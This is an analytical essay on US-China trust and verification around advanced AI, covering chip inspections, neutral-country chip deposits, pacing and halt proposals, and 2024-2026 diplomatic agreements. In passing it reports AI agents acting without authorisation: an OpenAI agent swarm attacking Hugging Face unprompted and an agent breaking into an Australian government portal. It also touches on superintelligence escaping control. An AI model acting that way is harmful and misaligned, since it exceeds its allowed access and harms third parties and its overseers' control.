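Insiders may be B's best source of information about hidden projects, and protecting whistleblowers requires no new technology. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. A could lower both figures by choosing unusually loyal staff. If AI takes over most AI research, A will also need fewer people, so whistleblowing may become less reliable when B needs it most.

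### When checking can replace trust

Inspection can replace trust when inspectors can observe what B fears early enough for B to respond. If both governments agree not to run a training project above a certain size at a declared site, B needs reliable meters and a plan for what to do if the readings are wrong, but it does not need to believe that A is honest.

The time B has to detect cheating and respond depends on how quickly A could gain a decisive strategic advantage after it started to cheat. Suppose this would take six months and B needs four months to respond. B then has to discover the cheating within two months, so inspections every three months would be too infrequent. If AI research sped up and A needed only three months, even instant detection would not give B enough time.

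Checking for hidden sites can reduce B's need to trust A but can't eliminate it. Good intelligence might lower B's estimate of the chance of a secret project from 30% to 5%, but B would still have to accept the remaining risk or prepare for it. Inspections also can't guarantee that A will keep admitting inspectors once nobody can punish it for turning them away.

The missing tools might not be ready in time. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computers, because manufacturers would have to design them and owners would have to replace old chips. A complete system, including a neutral data centre, would take governments a few years of serious effort.

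There is little sign that this effort has begun. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) proposes that governments start by checking where exported chips are and what their buyers use them for, partly as practice for later international agreements. Remote video inspections are already fairly well established, so governments could begin soon. These checks would only detect violations, and someone would still have to respond to them.

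### Weapons that fire only in defence

Some more speculative proposals would limit what A could do even if its leaders wanted to attack. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested in 1987 that states build "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that stop their owners from using them to attack. Such a weapon might, for instance, unlock only after its sensors had detected an enemy attack.

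Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing them, but the government has the codes. An active shield would have to restrain the government itself. B would need to inspect the weapons, make sure that A could not remove the limits, and check that A was not building ordinary weapons somewhere else. Active shields would also have to make up most of A's arsenal, since otherwise A could attack with the rest.

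A might feed its own weapons false evidence of an attack to unlock them. B might hide a real attack so that A's defences stayed locked. Each government would therefore want the rules to depend on signals that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts down when it enters B's airspace, would be harder to fool because it depends only on the missile's location. But A could not use that missile to retaliate against B either, so A would give up part of its deterrent.

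Missile defences are a problem for this idea. Even interceptors that fire only at incoming missiles, which seems purely defensive, could help A win a war that it had started. After a surprise attack by A, they could shoot down the few missiles that B had left. To prevent this, the interceptors would have to determine who had attacked first, which is much harder for a machine to do during a nuclear war than detecting an incoming missile.

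### Penalties that take effect automatically

A could also arrange to lose something valuable if it launched a first strike. For example, a device might cut the power to A's main military data centres when it detected such a strike. B could inspect the device in advance, and A's leaders would have no say afterwards in whether the penalty applied. A might evade the penalty by building spare data centres without the device. B could also trigger the device with forged evidence, or a fault could trigger it during a crisis and leave A exposed.

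The Iran nuclear deal offers a partial precedent. Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231 of 2015, a party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's allies could not use their own vetoes to block the sanctions, as they normally could.

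Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The penalty was formally automatic, but its effect still depended on whether governments would enforce it.

The snapback also applied only to Iran, the weaker side, so the United States faced no UN sanctions when it left the deal in 2018. A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint would have to work against the world's strongest state after it had become even stronger. This is the main reason for wanting a machine to impose the penalty. But diplomats could stop the snapback with a vote if it seemed to be a mistake, and a machine that nobody could stop would frighten everyone, including B.

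### A third of the chips in a neutral country

Patell and Guest suggest a less drastic forfeit. A could keep many of its AI chips in another country, N, over which it had little control, and use them over the internet. If A broke its promise, N could seize or destroy them. Most deposits must eventually be returned, so an aggressive A could wait until then to break its promise. But A could keep using its chips while N held them, so this deposit could stay in place indefinitely.

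Suppose A has 75% of the world's AI computing power and B has 15%, roughly the American and Chinese shares in May 2025. A puts a third of its chips in N, which leaves it with 50% at home and 25% in N. B can count the chips in N and check that they are running. If A attacks B, and N responds by switching the chips off, A's advantage over B falls from 5 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. If N instead gives B the chips in working order, A has 50% and B has 40%, an advantage of only 1.25 to 1. B would therefore much prefer a deal in which it received the chips, and A would strongly oppose one.

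A would also lose time. If its stock of chips normally doubled every year, it would need about seven months to get back to where it was. That is about as long as Pimpale's estimate of the American lead over China, although a seven-month delay in buying chips would not necessarily set A's models back by the same amount. The forfeit is most likely to work while A still has to stay ahead of B in research, because such a delay could then erase its whole lead.

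The forfeit would be weaker if A bought new chips and kept them all at home. If A's total stock doubled this way, the share of its chips in N would fall from a third to a sixth. A might also have hidden chips from the start. If A declared nine million, sent three million of those to N and hid another three million, the real share in N would be a quarter. The forfeit therefore depends on an accurate count of A's chips, which inspectors find very difficult to make.

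N might also fail to act. Its government would have to punish the world's most powerful state within hours, knowing that it could be the next target. A could threaten N in advance or seize the site on the day of the attack. N would have a better chance if it could disable the chips as soon as it learned of the attack, since A would then have to strike B and N at the same time.

Even if N kept its word, the forfeit would stop mattering once A could dominate B with only the chips it had at home. Suppose dominating B would take 80% of A's present computing power, and A has 67% at home and the rest in N. A needs the chips in N for now, but if better algorithms halve the computing power required each year, it will no longer need them in about three months. If AI-run factories let A double its stock of chips every three months instead of every year, it could also replace the forfeited third in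 less than two months.

The forfeit might fail even earlier if A used the chips in N to design its weapons. Once factories had built those weapons, A could lose every chip in N and still keep all its missiles and interceptors. B would need A to accept the forfeit, and to keep adding to it, well before that point. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to give up so much control, and they are not sure that it should.

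## Proposals for cooperation and the trust each one needs

Inspections and penalties would have to be part of a wider agreement about who builds powerful AI and how fast. Companies, researchers and governments have proposed several such agreements, which differ mainly in who would have to trust whom.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends that the United States and its allies build a long lead and then negotiate with China from strength. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also calls for slowing AI research, first in the democracies and later together with China. Other proposals would have the leading state share its gains from AI, or would replace national projects with a joint one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted an agreement to halt work on superintelligence. Another plan would have middle powers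 act without waiting for the United States or China, and China has its own proposals.

| Proposal | What each state gives up | What it must believe about the others | What happens if one cheats | Is fear of domination the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting democratic lead | The leader gives up almost nothing; China loses its chance to catch up | China must believe that the United States will not exploit its lead | China can do less about it the longer the lead grows | Yes, but the fear is of China |
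| Coordinated slowing | Both sides give up speed | Each must believe that the other is slowing down too | The cheat gains ground until the other speeds up again | Mainly loss of control; fear of China limits the slowdown |
| Sharing benefits or power | The leader gives up money, technology or some control; others limit their own projects | Others must believe that the leader will keep sharing | The leader stops sharing, and the others restart from behind | One reason among several |
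| A joint programme | All give up their national projects | No member will seize the programme or run a secret one | The cheat leaves with what it has learned | The main reason for some supporters |
| A mutual halt | All give up work towards superintelligence | No other state has a hidden project | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Secondary to loss of control |
| A middle-power coalition | Members give up superintelligence and some trade | Other members will keep up costly trade restrictions | The coalition weakens | Yes, along with loss of control |
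| China's proposals | The United States gives up export controls; China gives up little that is binding | China wants shared rules and not just time to catch up | Nothing specific | Yes, as opposition to monopoly |

### Leading first, bargaining later

Anthropic describes two versions of the year 2028. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the worse one, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and military. To get the better outcome, Anthropic wants the US government to close the gaps in its export controls, stop distillation and promote American AI abroad. It expects computing power to matter most, and cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

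Anthropic gives two main reasons for wanting a lead. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work for them. A close race would also make AI less safe, because companies with a competitor just behind them would rush their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. B has some interest in the second reason too, since A is less likely to lose control of its systems if it is in less of a hurry.

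But this plan requires far more trust from China than from the United States. Anthropic supports talks on AI safety and hopes for peaceful relations, but it proposes no limit on what the United States could do with its lead, so China would have to rely on the character of American democracy. In the earlier example, if a longer lead doubles B's estimate of the probability that A will gain a decisive strategic advantage, it halves the chance of exploitation that B can tolerate. A would have to earn much more of B's trust just to keep B from attacking, while tightening chip controls that probably make B trust it less.

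In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that a large American lead could make China think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI. He also asks what the lead would be in, since the United States could have the best model while China had more robots and drones.

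Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". That may be true once the advantage exists, but it doesn't address the years before then, when China can see the advantage coming. Anthropic addresses those years better when it says that the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won, because Chinese leaders who believed this would have less to fear from being behind. But in the same paper, Anthropic urges Washington to "lock in" its lead and calls 2026 a "breakaway opportunity", and Chinese readers may take those phrases more seriously.

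### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They worried that AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A government could therefore agree to it without giving up anything or trusting anyone.

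Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why companies find it hard to slow down alone. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, only outside enforcement could help. The employees' signatures suggest that it may be a trust dilemma instead, in which case assurances about the other companies might be enough. But signing requires little sacrifice, and employees do not decide what their companies do.

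Amodei proposed three steps in September. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with legal help from their governments. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make them safe.

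He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability might greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei does not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime, so his plan, as Bauschard explains, lets American companies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they are seven months ahead and slow to two-thirds of their old speed while Chinese companies maintain theirs, the lead is gone after 21 months, in which the American companies have done 14 months' work. They have gained seven months for safety, and would gain the same at any other reduced speed. With a 24-month lead, they could gain 24 months.

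Amodei wants stricter export controls along with a slowdown because, he argues, a wider lead over the next three to five years could make it easier for both sides to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Talks with China would start with a ban on AI help for biological weapons, then cover safety tests before release, and later perhaps a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. He considers a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

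The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that his plan has the United States slowing down and widening its lead at the same time. The article draws on a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, but having fewer chips doesn't make it stop. If that is right, the United States might do better to show Beijing its data on incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Fewer chips could still slow the sprint, so export controls might protect an American slowdown without making China want to join it.

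The political response has been poor so far. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global governance.

*America First*, an online essay, discusses whether the United States could slow down alone, since it needs China's agreement only if China might overtake it. Anthropic's claims partly support this idea. If Chinese laboratories stay close by distilling American models, slower American progress would leave them with less to copy, and they might take much longer than seven months to catch up. But Anthropic also credits those laboratories with world-class talent, so Washington would take a large risk by assuming that they could only copy.

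A speed limit would also require a way to measure speed. Amodei models his proposal on SALT, the US-Soviet arms talks that led to limits on missile launchers in 1972. Satellites could count launchers, but The New Indian Express points out that nobody can measure AI self-improvement from outside. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the AI frontier at all.

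Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder limit on how many gigawatts of new data centres the United States and China may build. The two governments could check this more easily. The 1963 test ban treaty similarly banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other states could detect, but not tests underground. A cap on data centres would delay progress but not stop it, because better algorithms would let existing chips do more each year.

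Domestic critics ask who should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but he notes that Amodei's company is winning it, and he does not want the industry to regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that expensive rules will protect established companies from new ones. Bank examiners work for the regulator, but the article reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

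In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) answered part of this criticism by outlining a law that would require audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new generation every three months, a 14-day wait could lengthen the cycle by about 15%, and a 90-day wait could roughly double it. Anthropic gives something up by delaying, so the delay is more convincing than a signature. But B would hear about it from Anthropic and from evaluators that Anthropic had let in.

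### Sharing the gains

The leader could also make its lead less threatening by sharing the benefits of AI. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) describes a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home and keep dangerous systems from spreading. Members would also share the benefits of AI, partly to make up for the burden of regulation.

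A could share benefits without sharing much power. Giving B money, new medicines or supervised use of a model a generation behind A's best would hardly change the balance of power between them. An unrestricted copy of A's best model, or a vote on how A could use it, would make B much stronger relative to A. China might accept benefits in return for modest steps, such as keeping dangerous models from terrorists, but it would be unlikely to shut down its most advanced programme for benefits alone, because it would have little to fall back on if the United States stopped sharing. Access can end quickly, as it did when an American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models.

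A phased deal could help. B might pause its programme without dismantling it, and restart if A broke the agreement. But the option to restart would be worth less each month that A kept improving its own systems. If B was seven months behind when it paused, and A stopped sharing two years later, B would restart 31 months behind. A would therefore have to slow down too, or give B enough during the pause to keep B's position from getting worse.

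American critics would object that sharing helps a rival. A could respond by sharing mainly what helps B defend itself, such as software that repairs weaknesses in B's networks or tools that detect new epidemics early. B could keep using these after a quarrel, and stronger networks would make B harder to dominate. A would find that last effect hardest to accept, because the gifts that reassure B most usually reduce A's power over it.

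The Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped pay for Western Europe's recovery after the Second World War, is a common precedent for sharing AI. It strengthened American alliances and benefited both sides. However, the United States also nominally invited the Soviet Union, which refused partly because it suspected that American money would bring American influence. China could suspect the same of shared AI, especially if the United States could switch it off.

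### One joint programme

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that a Multinational AGI Consortium be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other projects and share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues are mainly worried about extinction, but other supporters of a joint programme start from the fear of domination. These supporters expect states to be tempted to attack a national project early, because nobody can tell beforehand when AI will become decisive. States would have much less reason to attack a project that they partly owned.

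The members would still have to trust one another inside the programme. The country hosting the computers could seize them, and researchers could take what they had learned home to a secret national project. Members could reduce the risk of seizure by splitting the computers between several countries, or by requiring several governments to approve each major use. But then one unwilling government could block any major use, even in an emergency. Baruch's insistence in 1946 that no state should be able to veto punishment shows how contentious such rules can be.

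ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is evidence that rivals can run a large technical project together. Its members include China, Russia, the United States and the European Union, all of which stayed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But ITER is many years late, and nobody expects it to give one member power over the others.

A joint programme could also create the danger it was meant to prevent. If it succeeded, whoever controlled it might have the power that everyone had feared A would gain. Shared control is probably safer than control by one state while all the members need one another, but a member would have most to gain from seizing control just as the system was nearing completion.

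### Stopping altogether

Under the draft agreement MIRI published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, probably took about twenty times as many operations as the ban would allow. Governments would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made compliance harder to check. People could keep using existing AI systems. MIRI mainly fears that a superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone, though it also mentions conflict between states.

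The general idea has attracted public support. According to AI Safety Newsletter, a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a moratorium on superintelligence drew over 50,000 signatures.

A halt would reduce the fear of domination more than any other proposal, because no state that kept to it could use superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. B would not have to guess how A would behave with such power, but it would have to be sure that A had no hidden project. Satellites can reliably spot only sites with about 10,000 H100s, while 16 fit in two ordinary servers. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit, so one small secret cluster would not achieve much. A hundred such clusters would reach it in under three weeks if their owner could link them efficiently.

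A halt would also make cheating more valuable. Suppose a secret project makes progress at a twentieth of the leaders' old speed. It would fall further behind in an open race, but if everyone else stopped, in ten years it would gain on them by as much as they used to progress in six months. That might matter a great deal if an intelligence explosion followed.

Daniel Kokotajlo's plan partly avoids this problem because open projects would continue. The United States and China would each regulate their own companies and check what the other was doing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. A covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones, but this argument would not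 apply under a full halt, when the open projects would stop too. Governments would also have to find the data centres first, and Epoch AI had located only a small part of the world's leading chips.

If Kokotajlo's deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new machines. Alternatively, the United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China could put its own in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's machines without killing anyone, and no neutral country would need the courage to punish a superpower. But the two sides would have to trust each other not to use the switches in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

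MIRI's draft agreement relies on harsher measures. Members could respond to a secret project with sanctions, then sabotage or even military strikes, so a failed halt could come to closely resemble Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. AI Impacts, a research group, doubts that a mutual pause is so hard to arrange. It notes that Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have all warned of a huge risk, and asks why they could not agree to pause and then talk to China's leader. This is a fair challenge to the view that the race is inevitable. But the four men cannot commit their governments, and MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

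### Middle powers and China

Most countries would be affected by these bargains without having negotiated them. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) suggests that middle powers agree not to build superintelligence and restrict trade with countries that continue to work on it. The restrictions would become more severe as more countries joined, until even the United States and China were better off joining than staying outside. Amadori and colleagues think a middle power would lose its independence if a superpower won the race, and might lose everything if nobody could control the superintelligence.

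Some middle powers have leverage, such as the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Japan, which supplies many of the materials for making chips. But Japan and many European countries depend on American military protection, which the United States could threaten to withdraw. Members of a coalition would have to trust one another to accept such risks, because each could gain by leaving the others to impose the restrictions. Countries could join more easily if the first measures required little sacrifice, but those measures would put little pressure on a superpower that thought it was about to win.

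From India's point of view, Amodei's plan has a different fault. The New Indian Express notes that every measure he would use to slow China would also slow a country in third place. A middle power could therefore see a democratic lead as a permanent ranking that puts it near the bottom, even if it trusted the United States more than China.

China presents its own plans as a remedy for this kind of inequality. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 China added an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would tentatively be based in Shanghai. Under these proposals, every country would have an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. China opposes technological monopolies and exclusive blocs, wants the United Nations to play a central role, offers help to developing countries, and calls for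 people to keep control of AI.

American officials would have reason to doubt this offer. The United States would have to give up its export controls, while China would accept no inspections or penalties of comparable weight. China is behind at the frontier, so equal access would also help it catch up. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. China could reply that American proposals are just as self-interested, since they favour the country in the lead. Both complaints have some force. Washington would learn more about China's intentions from an invitation to inspect a few large Chinese data centres than from another declaration.

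### The race as a lobbying argument

Several of these plans assume that the United States and China are racing, and critics say companies have used the idea of a race for their own benefit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate in 2018 that if the United States restricted innovations such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese ones. He was testifying after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI and later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach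 the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the national security case for dropping safety rules to win a race holds only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down, and going faster makes the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country could give up its safety rules for a lead that disappeared within a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. Even if safety rules used up a tenth of that, the ratio would be 9 to 1.

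Abiri's point about short leads also counts against Anthropic's plan. Anthropic would reply that Chinese companies have kept up by smuggling chips and distilling American models, and that the United States could make its lead last by stopping both practices. Years of export controls have not yet produced a lasting lead, but nobody knows how small the gap would have been without them.

A company's warning about China can be true even if the company profits from it. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and some of the people who warn about it, including Amodei, want more regulation, not less. But Chinese officials can also read American advertisements and Senate testimony. When a military contractor calls for victory in an "AI war", those officials cannot easily tell whether it just wants a contract or lighter rules, and they may reasonably prepare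 for the possibility that it wants China's defeat.

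## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China have not adopted any of these plans, but they have agreed on more modest arrangements: a principle about nuclear weapons, regular talks, a channel for reporting AI accidents and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. These deal with mistakes and misuse, and none covers what either country would do with a decisive strategic advantage.

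### From Lima to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

Joe Biden, then the American president, and Xi Jinping took the first step in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The principle was worth recording because a machine that responded to a false alarm by itself could start a nuclear war. But neither government had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine, so neither gave anything up, and they still had no agreed way to check each other's launch procedures.

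A weaker state might even lose something by making such a promise. If B fears that A could kill its leaders in a surprise attack, it may want a system that can retaliate without them, which a strict rule of human control would forbid. B could let junior officers order a launch instead, but that would increase the risk of accidents.

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese announcement gave neither a date nor an agenda. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the summit could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, and it mostly did not. In July the two sides were still settling when to meet, according to the Washington Examiner's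 *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks would be the first on AI under Trump. Officials met once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024.

### The September agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents, and that "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers" was very important, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. The next day he listed the dangers he wanted both sides to recognise, including uncontrollable AI agents and hackers who do not work for a state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

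Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both texts. In the White House text, released late on 25 September, the two governments establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits and promise a communication channel for "SI incidents". The State Council's text of 26 September has almost the same wording but uses the names "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

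The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Both governments take the term to mean AI in general, and nothing in either text shows that they have begun negotiating over systems far more capable than humans.

The two countries have held at least one formal session of the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that China's Commerce Ministry counted the September discussion as the first session and expected the next before the end of November. The White House's phrase "next exchange" fits that account, although Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* calls the November talks "inaugural". *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reported that the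 two sides had set the second session for 27 November.

Bessent and He lead the dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. Both officials are influential, but this arrangement ties the dialogue to the state of the trade relationship, and neither man has authority over his country's military. The two governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The day Stan's article appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI worldwide and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role.

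### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Bessent gave the fullest account of American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about how much the two countries differed.

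Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. China objected and threatened countermeasures, but Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen on 18 November for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and the two met the next day. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, by China's account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI.

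On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Voice of America reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that Trump confirmed there would be "joint guardrails".

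Even Bessent's description of what the understanding covered varied, from "any" military decision to only "major military actions" or the launch of a "major military operation". Letting a drone choose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the others. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do.

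Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. If a system proposed 600 targets in an hour and an officer had to approve each one, the officer would have six seconds per target, and either government could still truthfully say that a human was involved.

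The understanding also does little to reduce the fear of domination, even if the two countries define its terms well. A could attack B without violating the understanding, as long as A's president personally ordered every step.

On 19 November, the day before Bessent's interview, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The phrase goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. A decisive strategic advantage could make its first half false by allowing one state to win a nuclear war. The second half would then be only that state's promise not to fight one.

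### What each step adds to trust

An agreement can build trust by giving one side information about the other, by penalizing broken promises, or by letting each side check what the other does. By these standards, the agreements between the United States and China so far have added little trust.

| Step | On record from | What one side could learn about the other | Cost of breaking it | Way of checking it |
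|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Both governments | Its stated position | None specified | None |
| AI dialogue (May and September 2026) | Both governments | What its officials choose to say | None specified | None |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Which accidents it admits to | None specified | Partly, if events bear out the message |
| Exchange of testing methods (expected) | Bessent's speech | How it looks for dangers in its models | None specified | Partly, by repeating the tests |
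| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | US officials, orally | Its stated position | None specified | None |

The exchange of testing methods is the most promising item, though Bessent has so far said only that he expects it to happen. If China explained how it checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, American researchers could run the same test on a Chinese model that anyone can download. They would learn whether the test was serious, and perhaps whether China's reported results were true. This would not give them any information about models that the Chinese army kept to itself.

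The dialogue could become more valuable if officials met often enough to notice when the other side's account changed. At present, much of the trust seems to rest on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". This illustrates the type shift problem, because even if Xi believes him completely, the assurance may not hold after Trump leaves office in two years.

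### What an incident channel can and cannot do

Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in the eastern Mediterranean. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Otherwise, Soviet officers who saw them on radar might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

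AI agents could cause similar confusion. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and could not easily tell whether a government had ordered it. Washington could tell China that the agent was out of control, identify the machines it was using and say when they would go offline. If the intrusion stopped at the stated time, China would have some evidence that the message was true.

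How much the message helped would depend on how often Washington lied and how quickly it noticed its own accidents. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion is an accident and a 70% chance that it is an attack. Suppose also that Washington notices and reports half of all real accidents in time, and falsely reports one attack in ten as an accident. If a message arrives, the chance of an accident rises to about 68%. If no message arrives, it falls to about 19%. (The numbers are invented.)

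China would then be more suspicious after a silence than if there were no channel, so the channel could make an unreported accident more dangerous. Such silences are likely, because the government depends on the companies to tell it what has happened, and the companies may not know. OpenAI says that its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and that it did not realise until 20 July that they had probably done it.

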